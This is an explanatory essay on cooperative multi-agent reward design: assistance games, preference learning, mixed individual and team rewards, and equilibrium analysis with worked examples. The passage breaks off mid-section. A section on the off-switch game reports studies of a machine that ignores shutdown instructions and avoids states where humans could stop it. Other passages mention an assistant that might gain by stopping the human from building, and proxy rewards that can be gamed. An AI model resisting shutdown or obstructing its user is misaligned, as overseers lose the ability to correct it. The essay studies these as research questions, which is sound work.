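# Cooperative objectives among learning agents as a way to encode user preferences and expert knowledge

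## Rewards, preferences and games: the background

A cooperative objective is a set of rewards that makes several learning agents gain from each other's success. Engineers use such objectives to get a team of robots or programs to do a job together. They might also help with the harder problem of encoding user preferences and expert knowledge in a machine when nobody can write either as a formula.

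The agents learn by reinforcement learning. An agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards slightly less weight than earlier ones. The reward alone defines the task, so if it leaves out something that matters, training does not push the agent to attend to it.

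### What a hand-written reward leaves out

Rewards often leave things out, even when specialists write them. HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, comes with its own rewards for walking and crawling. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) scored 67 learned policies on these rewards. Nine earned more than three quarters of the available reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reward. There were only two raters, both co-authors of the study, but a robot rocking in place is clearly not crawling.

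In a second, more serious case from the same work, a robot was trained to scratch an itch in Assistax, a simulation of robots that care for patients. It scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reward left out the patient's own view of how a scratch should feel. It also left out specialist knowledge of how much force a human arm can take, which robot-safety engineers have written down in an international technical specification. Task descriptions tend to state what the machine should achieve and leave out most of how it should do so, which is where users and experts have the most to add.

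Some goals are also hard to measure. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use driving as an example. A designer may want to minimise passenger discomfort, but a car's sensors cannot measure it directly, so the designer has to reward a proxy such as a satisfaction score, which can be gamed. Shi and Knox note that reward design remains largely a job for experts, who work by trial and error and still end up with behaviour that people do not prefer.

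Other goals never occur to the designer. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a designer, Alice, who writes a reward while thinking only of places without lava. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in those places, so Alice's tests could not have revealed the omission. The paper's influential conclusion is that a machine should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer meant, not as its definition. A reward can also be wrong because the user misunderstands the machine. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) proposes that people choose a reward according to what they believe the agent can do and how they think it will respond, and that the reward is misspecified when the resulting policy fails to meet their expectations.

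One way to avoid these problems is to infer the reward from people's judgements instead of writing it. In a preference comparison, a person looks at two recorded behaviours and says which is better, and a model fitted to many such answers supplies the reward. Chatbot developers rely heavily on this method. However, reinforcement learning grew up with rewards that behave like fixed functions, where the same action in the same state always earns the same value, whereas people's preferences change over time and differ from one person to the next. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this difficulty through the history of the field. A reward model for a chatbot typically pools the answers of many paid raters into one score, and it is not obvious whose wishes that score represents.

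### One principal or several

A principal is a person on whose behalf an agent acts. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls a problem "vertical" when there is one clear principal and the task is to align the machine's goals with that person's. If this succeeds, person and machine have purely common interests. A problem is "horizontal" when there are several principals whose preferences all count. Even if every machine serves its own user perfectly, the users may want different things, so bargaining, trust and commitment come into play. Most of the failures described so far are vertical, but pooling many raters' judgments into one score treats a horizontal problem as a vertical one.

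Horizontal failures already show up in current systems. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave AI agents 77 scenarios in which several users' requests compete for one resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a shared computing budget. They compared one agent serving all the users with a team of agents serving one user each. The teams did worse for the group in all four environments. With the computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best attainable value, while a team achieved 30% when its agents could message each other and 7% when they couldn't.

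Firmer instructions to every agent closed the gap in the clinic, raising the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. The study shows that serving each user competently is not enough to serve them all. It tested ready-made language models working from prompts, however, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if a designer linked the agents' rewards in training.

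### Games between learning agents

The standard model for agents that learn side by side is the Markov game, which the textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treats under its other name, the stochastic game. At each step:

- every agent *i* observes the state *s* and chooses an action *aᵢ*;
- the choices together form a joint action *a*, and the state changes to *s′* with probability *T(s′ | s, a)*;
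- each agent *i* receives its own reward *Rᵢ(s, a, s′)*.

With a single agent, the model reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. With several agents, the kind of game depends on how their reward functions relate to each other. In a common-reward game, every agent receives the same reward, so *R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ*. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which agents gather food. In the common-reward version, every agent gets +1 whenever any agent collects an item. In another version, only the agents that collected it get +1.

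There is a good deal of room between a common reward and wholly separate ones. In a mixed reward, each agent receives a share of the task reward and a share of an individual preference reward, which expresses how its user, or an expert, would like the task done:

*rᵢ = α · r_task + (1 − α) · r_pref,i*

The mixing weight α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the agents have a common reward, and at α = 0 each one pursues only its own preference reward.

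Three ideas from game theory help judge the agents' behaviour. Agent *i*'s expected total reward is *Uᵢ(π)* when the agents follow the joint policy π, which consists of one policy for each agent. A joint policy π is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own *Uᵢ* by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. It is Pareto-optimal if no other joint policy makes at least one agent better off without making any worse off. A social welfare function combines the expected rewards of all the agents into one score. The simplest is the sum, though some writers prefer the product or the lowest individual reward. The choice matters a great deal when the rewards belong to people.

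With a common reward the last two ideas coincide, since whatever is best for one agent is best for all. The target is then unambiguous, but it can still be hard to learn because the agents receive only one number for the whole team. As Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, this shared signal does not distinguish an agent that does something useful from one that gets in the way. Working out who contributed what is the problem of credit assignment. Individual rewards are easier to learn from, but they can create conflicts between what suits each agent and what suits the group.

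### A running example

A small game illustrates most of the arguments. Two agents, each with its own user, choose between two routes, L and R. The common task reward is 4 if both choose L, 2 if both choose R and 1 if they differ. Each user privately prefers that their own agent take R, which is worth 3 to that user whatever the other agent does, while L is worth 0.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Common task reward | Preference reward, user 1 | Preference reward, user 2 |
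|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | L | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| L | R | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| R | L | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| R | R | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The formula above turns each row into what the agents receive. Suppose α = 0.5, agent 1 chooses L, and agent 2 chooses R. Agent 1 receives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and agent 2 receives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

### What "stable" means, and why it does not mean "good"

People who ask whether cooperating agents are stable may have any of three things in mind.

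They may mean the Nash condition, under which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Whether a set of policies meets this condition doesn't depend on how the agents arrived at them.

They may mean that learning converges, so that the policies stop changing as training goes on. An equilibrium can exist without learning ever reaching it. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; one player wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose a side at random with equal probability. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, observes that learners which always play whatever currently looks best will cycle through the same choices forever, however carefully the engineer tunes them. The deeper problem is that each agent is part of the others' environment, so whenever one improves, the others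 face a different task.

Or they may mean that the outcome survives a change of members or incentives, such as a new agent joining or a user's preferences shifting. Agents that have trained only with each other can handle such changes poorly. Dafoe and colleagues mention self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with assertive human drivers, who inch forward at junctions, for example.

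None of the three guarantees a good result. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the classic example. In Garrido-Merchán's version, two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives an agent more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, with a total of 2 instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation. A designer who requires only that the agents reach equilibrium will therefore get the lower total. The price of anarchy is one measure of such losses. Conversely, the outcome with the highest total may not be an equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues show this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each may swerve or stay on course. Either driver would gain by departing from the highest-total outcome and staying on course.

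A common reward removes the conflict of interest behind the Prisoner's Dilemma but not bad equilibria. Suppose two agents each earn 10 if they pick the same option out of two, and nothing otherwise. Both picking the first option is an equilibrium, as is both picking the second. If each agent tosses a coin to choose, they earn only 5 each on average, but this is also an equilibrium because neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

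The itch-scratching robot illustrates a more basic reason for caution. The Nash condition compares the rewards that the designer wrote, as do the usual measures of welfare when researchers apply them to agents. If those rewards omit the patient's pain, a team of care robots can satisfy all three senses of stability and still hurt people.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists five aims for learning methods that Shoham and colleagues set out in 2007: convergence, a best response to opponents whose strategies do not change, equilibrium, a guaranteed minimum payoff, and social welfare. No existing algorithm achieves all five in general games, so anyone who builds a system of learning agents has to decide which aims to give up.

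Researchers have proposed five ways to encode user preferences and expert knowledge in cooperative objectives. People and machines can share one reward; agents can keep individual preferences alongside the team's reward; a team can learn its reward from comparisons; designers can build expert knowledge into the rewards; and self-interested agents can receive a share of each other's rewards. Researchers disagree about whether such agents settle into stable behaviour, whose preferences they end up serving, and whether the outcomes are good for users and for everyone else.

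## The case for one reward shared by people and machines

The most direct way to tie a machine to a person's wishes is to give both of them the person's reward. Nobody has to write this reward down, because the person knows it well enough to act on it and the machine has to infer it from what the person does. This is the α = 1 case of the mixed reward, where the machine has no preference reward of its own because the common reward already includes the person's preferences.

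*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed this arrangement, now often called an assistance game. The arrangement addresses a flaw in inverse reinforcement learning, an older method in which a machine watches an expert and infers the reward that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. That method assumes the expert works as if nobody were watching. But someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches a robot very little about where the spare coffee is. A person who knows the robot is learning would slow down and explain, and a good robot would ask questions.

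### The game

An assistance game is a Markov game with two players, a human (H) and a machine (M), and a common reward. To the usual set of states *S*, actions and transition probabilities, it adds:

- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward *R(s, aᴴ, aᴹ; θ)* that both players receive;
- a probability distribution *P₀(s₀, θ)* over starting states and parameters, which both players know;
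- a discount factor γ for later rewards.

At the start, chance draws θ and reveals it only to the human. After that, both players see the state and each other's actions. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected discounted reward. θ can stand for anything that settles what the task is, such as a taste for one product over another, the plan of a house or the tests a program must pass. The human may be an ordinary user or an expert, so both sorts of knowledge can enter by the same route. (With several people there is no single θ to find, and someone must decide how to weigh them.)

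Games in which players hold different information are usually very hard to solve. Here θ is the only private information, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a problem for one decision-maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The human applies the rule to the real θ, and the coordinator learns about θ from the resulting action. The hidden state is the pair (*s*, θ), so there are |*S*| × |Θ| hidden states. The machine needs to remember nothing about the past except its current probability distribution over θ.

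The drawback is that the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational.

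### When it pays to teach

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a machine make paperclips and staples. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the machine initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. The machine expects the human to be greedy and make whatever is worth most at the time.

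| Human makes | Reward now | Machine infers | Machine makes | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples (greedy) | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5, on average 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each (teaching) | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later. For any θ below one half, the greedy choice leads to a total reward of 92(1 − θ) and the teaching choice leads to 51, so the teaching choice is better when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it remains better until θ reaches 51/92. A greedy human would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

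A machine that assumes its user is acting greedily gives that user a reason to act differently. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards, demonstrations designed to teach gave the machine better estimates of the reward than expert demonstrations did. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher visited the other good spots too. The machine learned most when it assumed the human was moderately noisy. When it assumed the human was perfect, too many different rewards would lead to the same path.

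### Why the machine should ask and defer

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that is uncertain about its reward and cannot learn more about it behaves exactly as if the average of the possible rewards were the true one. In an assistance game, the human's behaviour is evidence about the reward, so the agent can benefit from waiting to see what the human does before it acts.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this to whether a machine would let someone turn it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. Switching off is worth 0. The action is worth *U* to the human, and only the human knows *U*.

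Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.6 to *U* = 10 and 0.4 to *U* = −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because a rational human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. In general, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the larger of E[*U*] and 0. It is strictly more whenever the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*, so the machine has a reason to defer to the human without being separately programmed to obey.

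The argument holds only if the machine is uncertain and the human usually chooses well. If the human in this example chooses wrongly with probability *p*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*p*, and the machine does better to act alone once *p* exceeds 0.4. If the machine is 95% sure that the action is good, it does better to act alone once *p* exceeds 0.05. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to arbitrary machine beliefs and human errors, and found that five statistics determine what the machine does.

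A harder case is a machine whose uncertainty about its reward doesn't cover the actual error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a machine with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, which makes a large loss look like a gain. The faulty machine ignored the shutdown instruction because its model didn't allow for the error. Forcing it to obey the instruction solved the problem in the simplest game, but not in one where the machine could avoid the states in which a human could stop it. A designer who forgets about lava when writing a reward can also forget it when listing the possible rewards, so I think this objection is right, though limited.

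### Teams that learn from comparisons

A machine can also learn the shared reward by asking directly. In the version by Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, the machine asks its human partner for preference comparisons between recordings of the pair at work. The human is both a teammate and a judge, so the machine has to learn what its partner likes and also what its partner is going to do. (Larger teams add the problem of who deserves the credit.)

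Two quantities describe how hard this is. Human flexibility is the number of policies the person is willing to follow. A cook who insists on fetching the bowl has one policy, and a cook who would also take it from the helper has two. Access to the human's policy is the share of training episodes in which the machine can find out what the human would do. In the other episodes it has to make up the human's actions, which it did at random in these experiments. The easiest case, "specified orchestration", has one human policy and full access to it. Bhambri and colleagues treat it as a loose upper bound on what such a team can achieve.

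In a simple video game, 20 people tried to cook and deliver onion soup with a computer helper. When they had to adapt to the helper as they went along, six took the bowl it passed them, and only two of those six finished. Ten ignored the helper's bowl and fetched their own, and all ten finished. With a fixed plan, everyone finished, and the main results show a time of 46 seconds, compared with 93 when adapting. The appendix gives different times, but the fixed plan is still faster. Participants found adapting more demanding, though the differences in reported frustration were modest. For deciding what to do next, frustration was 2.75 out of 5 when adapting and 2.2 with the fixed plan.

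This is weaker evidence for rigid plans than it looks, because the screen highlighted the next move in red in the fixed-plan condition, so participants were partly following instructions. Still, the study suggests that a machine should not rely on its user to adapt.

The locomotion experiments divided a simulated body between the partners. In one, the "human" moved a walker's right leg and the machine moved its left. Three existing algorithms for learning from comparisons did best under specified orchestration. In the cheetah task, performance fell when the human switched among three policies, and it collapsed when the machine lost access to the human's actions after the first 10% of training. A trained controller played the human and a script answered the comparisons, so the experiments did not involve a real person's preferences. Random actions are a crude guess at what a partner will do,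 and performance might drop much less if the machine had even a rough model of the human.

### From toy problems to Minecraft

For years, assistance games were small, typically with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a much larger one in the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan. The space measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks and allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players receive +1 for each block correctly placed or removed and −1 for each incorrect one.

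PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed to train an effective assistant. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The shared reward made learning harder because it also depended on the human's actions. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this changes the game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building. The best PPO version built only 7% of the house.

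The paper's algorithm separates predicting the human's goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next. A tree search, adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero, uses those predictions to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. This assistant built 27% of the house and cut the simulated human's actions from 200 to 158.

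Training also required a simulated human, and here the theory's rational human did badly. Models trained purely to maximise reward finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, whereas real people finished 25%. Models that imitated 18 recorded sessions with five people predicted single actions well but built too slowly. The best model combined imitation with planning and finished 26% in three minutes. With that model as the partner, the researchers compared their assistant with two that copy how today's assistants learn:

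| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the human | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Then tuned to imitate an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The results were similar with real people, who each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three helpers. They rated the assistance-game helper 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-tuned one 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game helper than alone. When a participant broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistance-game helper often removed the others.

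This study is the best evidence so far that the approach can work beyond toy problems. It doesn't show that assistance games beat training on preference comparisons, because it didn't test that method, which would have required judging single moves in Minecraft, and that is too hard. A house plan is also a more exact goal than most users have in mind.

Requests made in language provide a test with vaguer goals. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user means. Before asking a question, it simulates the likely answers and estimates how much they would improve its final action. It asks only if the expected improvement over acting now outweighs the burden of interrupting the user.

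On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Always asking did about six points worse than the assistant. In a separate question-answering test, the assistant asked less when users could easily correct it afterwards, consistent with the theory. Language models with ordinary step-by-step reasoning tended to ask for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased, so more reasoning alone does not seem to produce this behaviour. All the users were simulated.

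### Reading people wrongly

Everything so far relies on a model of how people choose. If the model is wrong, the machine can draw confident but mistaken conclusions from good evidence. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) found that inferring rewards from behaviour is highly sensitive to many plausible errors in that model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) showed that none of the three main models of choice is robust even to small perturbations. Both results are about inference from behaviour in general. A user who can see and correct the machine's mistakes, as in Minecraft, is in a better position than one whom the machine only watches.

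Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, tested the assumption most specific to assistance games, that people act to teach the robot. Suppose a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and a person demonstrates by taking the pavement. A literal person, who is just walking, might do that even if grass were allowed, whereas a teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was. A robot that expects teaching therefore concludes that grass is forbidden, which is too strong a conclusion if the person was being literal.

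Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is never the less costly one. Write *U*(human, machine) for the shared payoff. Then:

*U*(teaching, expects teaching) ≥ *U*(teaching, expects literal) ≥ *U*(literal, expects literal) ≥ *U*(literal, expects teaching)

The first and last steps hold because each machine is the best response to the human it models. The middle step holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with the literal machine as a literal person does. So if the machine's model of its user is going to be wrong, a model of a literal user is safer.

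The data count against the teaching assumption more than the theorem does. They come from demonstrations by 60 people, some of whom knew that a learner would see what they did and that they would share in the learner's points. Even with these deliberate teachers, the machine built on the teaching assumption did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the literal one. Estimating how much each person was teaching did not help. A model that predicts people's actions better can even make the machine worse at inferring what they want.

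Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal machine can be impossible to steer. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, A or B, and only the person knows which. The person places the third block, which must go at the side for A but can go at the side or on top for B. If the literal robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, it will finish B whatever the person does. A robot that expects the person to teach it will infer A from a block at the side, because someone who wanted B would have put the block on top.

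Both sides can be right, as some arithmetic on this example shows. Suppose 70% of people want B, and the robot knows it. The literal robot always builds B and is right 70% of the time. The robot that expects teaching is always right with teachers. With literal people it is right 65% of the time, because half of those who want B put the block at the side and get A. Expecting teaching gains 30 points with teachers and loses 5 with everyone else, so it is the better choice if more than one person in seven teaches clearly. The theorem of Milli and Dragan ranks the mistakes without giving their probabilities. Their data suggest that real teachers are less clear than in the model, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only on this simple building task.

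### Agreeing on what actions mean

Even a perfectly rational person and machine can fail if they expect different conventions. In the route game with α = 1, both choosing R is an equilibrium worth 2, although both choosing L is worth 4. A person who expects the machine to take R should take R as well. Signals have the same problem, since one paperclip and one staple mean "make 50 of each" only if both players read them that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left this problem open and acknowledged that nobody can program a person to follow the optimal pair of policies.

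*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) showed that a human and an assistant can learn a convention by playing repeatedly. In each round the human sees the current θ and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both then see the reward. Over many rounds, the paper's algorithms guarantee on average about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The human's algorithm rarely changes policy, which gives the assistant time to adapt.

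This approach solves the coordination problem in principle, but it is demanding for the user. The guarantee holds only if the person also follows the prescribed algorithm, and the assistant needs to see the reward after every round. Specified orchestration avoids the problem more easily by fixing the human's plan in advance, but it allows no flexibility.

The method lets preferences change from round to round, as long as the changes do not depend on what has happened between the players. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that without this condition, there are fundamental limits to what an assistant can learn. This matters for an objection in *The Specification Trap* (2025), which holds that assistance games allow for doubt about which utility function a person has but not about whether the person has one. A fixed θ reasonably describes someone copying a house plan, but it is much less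 clear that it describes someone whose tastes are still forming, especially if the assistant is helping to form them.

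## The case for keeping individual preferences beside the team's reward

An assistance game has one person and one reward, but many teams serve several people. Those people may agree on what a group of machines should achieve but disagree about how, or several specialists may each prefer a particular way of doing their part. In a band, for example, each musician prefers some songs to others, but they all want to please the audience. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping individual preferences instead of merging them. Each agent receives the common task reward and also keeps a preference reward for doing the job its own way.

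Keeping individual preferences separate from the team's reward means the designer doesn't have to work out in advance how to combine everyone's preferences in one formula. Each preference can come from a recording of one person or program, whereas recording a whole team takes one person per agent and a new session whenever the team changes. Agents that nobody designed to work together can also cooperate, which researchers call ad hoc teamwork. Earlier work on ad hoc teamwork typically assumed that every member put the shared task first. Durugkar and colleagues dropped that assumption and were surprised to find that some attention to individual preferences can improve the team's results on the shared task.

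### Turning a way of working into a reward

The mixed reward is as introduced earlier, except that each agent *i* has its own mixing weight αᵢ. The task reward depends on all the agents' actions, while agent *i*'s preference reward depends only on the state, its own action and the next state.

Nobody has to write the preference reward. The starting point is a preferred policy, meaning the way the agent would act if it followed only its own habits. The method then has four steps:

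1. Run the preferred policy and record which action it takes in each state.
2. Train the agent to copy those actions, so that it begins with the habit.
3. Infer a reward from the recording with GAIL, an imitation method in which a second network learns to tell the agent's actions from the recorded ones. The agent earns more the harder it is to tell them apart.
4. Train all the agents on their mixed rewards, with each agent updating its own policy separately.

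The recording could come from a user or an expert, so it can convey either user preferences or expert knowledge. It will also contain any mistakes and accidental habits the person showed, and the method rewards the agent for repeating those too. In the experiments described below, programs produced all the recordings.

### How much weight the task needs

An agent with its own preferences may be tempted to abandon the plan that is best for the team. Durugkar and colleagues worked out how large α must be to remove the temptation. Take two agents with two actions each, and suppose the task reward is highest when both choose action 1. Call that reward *e₁₁*, and call agent A's preference reward in that case *a₁₁*. If A alone switches to action 2, the two rewards become *e₂₁* and *a₂₁*. Agent A does better to stay if

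*α·e₁₁ + (1 − α)·a₁₁ > α·e₂₁ + (1 − α)·a₂₁*

Now write δ(a) = *a₂₁ − a₁₁* for A's private gain from switching, and δ(e) = *e₂₁ − e₁₁* for the change in the task reward. Since *e₁₁* is the highest task reward, δ(e) is never positive. Rearranging gives:

- (1 − α)·δ(a) + α·δ(e) < 0
- δ(a) < α·(δ(a) − δ(e))
- **α > δ(a) / (δ(a) − δ(e))**

The last line applies when δ(a) is positive. If A has no private reason to switch and switching would hurt the team, any weight above zero is enough. Agent B must meet the same condition with its own figures, and if both conditions hold, the best outcome for the team is a Nash equilibrium. With more agents or actions, each agent must meet the condition for every alternative action while the others keep to the plan, so its highest threshold determines the weight it needs.

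In the running example, the team does best when both agents take route L. If one agent switches to R, its preference reward rises from 0 to 3 and the task reward falls from 4 to 1. So δ(a) = 3, δ(e) = −3, and the threshold is 3 / (3 + 3) = 0.5.

| Mixing weight α | Agent's reward if both take L | Agent's reward if it alone switches to R | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 | Switch |
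| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 | Stay |

Under the formula, the threshold is below 1 whenever switching reduces the team's reward. In a one-step game, there is therefore always some weight that keeps individual preferences in the objective and still makes the best team outcome an equilibrium. The range of such weights may be narrow, though. If each user valued R at 27 instead of 3, the threshold would be 27 / 30 = 0.9.

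That calculation also shows that α means little on its own. Multiplying every preference reward by nine moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Setting α to 0.7 therefore gives the task 70% of the importance only if the two rewards are on comparable scales, and a reward inferred from a recording has no natural scale.

The derivation covers a single step. Durugkar and colleagues extend it to longer tasks by requiring the same condition at every step, which works if the agents play the same game over and over. In a general Markov game, today's action also affects tomorrow's state, so δ(a) and δ(e) would have to measure changes in total future reward, and a designer will rarely know those in advance. The condition also leaves room for other equilibria, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. (In the running example, both agents taking R is one.)

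### Predators and chords

According to this analysis, preferences are at best harmless. Durugkar and colleagues then trained teams of four agents on two simulated tasks to see how preferences affect them in practice.

In the first task, four predators chase one prey on a 10 × 10 grid whose edges wrap around. They catch it only by surrounding it on all four sides. The team earns +1 for a catch, −1 if 100 steps go by without one, and 0 otherwise. The preferred policies are three published strategies that can catch the prey and one that moves at random.

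In the second task, four agents make music by each playing one of 12 notes at every step. The team earns reward when the four notes form a valid chord and loses reward for repeating itself or inverting the previous chord. Only 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations are valid, so agents playing at random would find one about once in 432 tries. The preferred policies favoured different sets of chords and differed in the weight they gave to avoiding repetition.

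Giving each of four agents one of four preferences allows 256 possible assignments. Durugkar and colleagues tested 23 of them with many sets of mixing weights and averaged the results over eight or nine runs. In both tasks, the best weights for a variety of assignments gave preferences some influence.

They then took one set of preferences for each task and searched for the best weights with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose which weights to try next.

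| | Predators | Chords |
|---|---|---|
| Trials needed | 34 | 29 |
| Best weights on the task (α), one per agent | 0.15, 0.09, 0.19, 0.35 | 0.98, 0.69, 0.95, 0.49 |
| Result | Prey caught in 17.68 steps on average, more than twice as good as the strongest baseline | More than three times better than agents with α = 1 |

Durugkar told Schiff, who wrote about the work for the university's computer science department, that being "a little selfish" led to faster learning. That describes the chord players fairly well, since two of them cared almost only about the task. The paper's label for those two, "mostly selfish", is reversed under its own formula. The predators were much more selfish than that, but three of the four available hunting preferences already led to a catch, so a predator that followed its own preference would often have helped the team anyway.

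Luck could explain some of the results from the 23 line-ups, because purely task-driven weights were only one option among many and another option would often have scored highest by chance. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the twofold and threefold gains.

A bigger problem for encoding user preferences is that both the scores and the search measured only the task, not how closely the agents kept to their preferences. A search like this one will reduce a preference's weight to almost nothing if that helps the team. If the first chord player's preference had belonged to a person, a weight of 0.98 on the task would have left that person with very little influence, and the search would still have counted as a success. The experiments show that preferences can help a team, but they did not test whether the team satisfies those preferences.

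### Is it the preference or the practice?

The preferred policies may simply teach the agents useful behaviour. A predator that already knows how to chase should learn to surround its prey sooner than one that starts from nothing, and a musician that favours certain chords avoids playing a lot of noise. If so, the agents gained from guidance, and calling that guidance a preference doesn't help explain the improvement.

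Durugkar and colleagues describe the purely task-driven agents in the search as having "no previous preferences", which suggests that these agents also missed the head start from copying. The researchers note that a GAIL reward can direct an agent's exploration, and that the preferences can be seen as simpler tasks that prepare the agents for the shared one.

They checked whether the gain came merely from more directed policies reducing the search. They report that it did not, in a single sentence that refers readers to an appendix. A preference for moving at random contains no knowledge of hunting, and it made the predators' results worse overall. Even so, predators with this preference did better at an intermediate weight than at α = 1, possibly because rewarding unpredictable moves encourages exploration, which developers often add to reinforcement learning on purpose.

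A cleaner experiment would give the task-driven agents the same pretraining and measure how much of the gain remained. Until someone does that, it seems safest to assume that guidance accounts for much of the gain. This hardly matters if the aim is to encode expert knowledge, because an expert's habits are valuable precisely when they help a team learn. It matters more for user preferences, which are worth respecting even when they do nothing for the task.

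### Does it help if the agents differ?

Variety is another possible source of the gain. Agents that want different things may drift into different roles instead of getting in each other's way. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a different kind of preference, which concerns how the rewards are divided and not how the work is done. Social psychologists call it social value orientation. An agent's orientation is an angle, and the agent loses reward when the actual division differs from it:

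- *φ* = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)
- *Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |φᵢ* (target) *− φ|*

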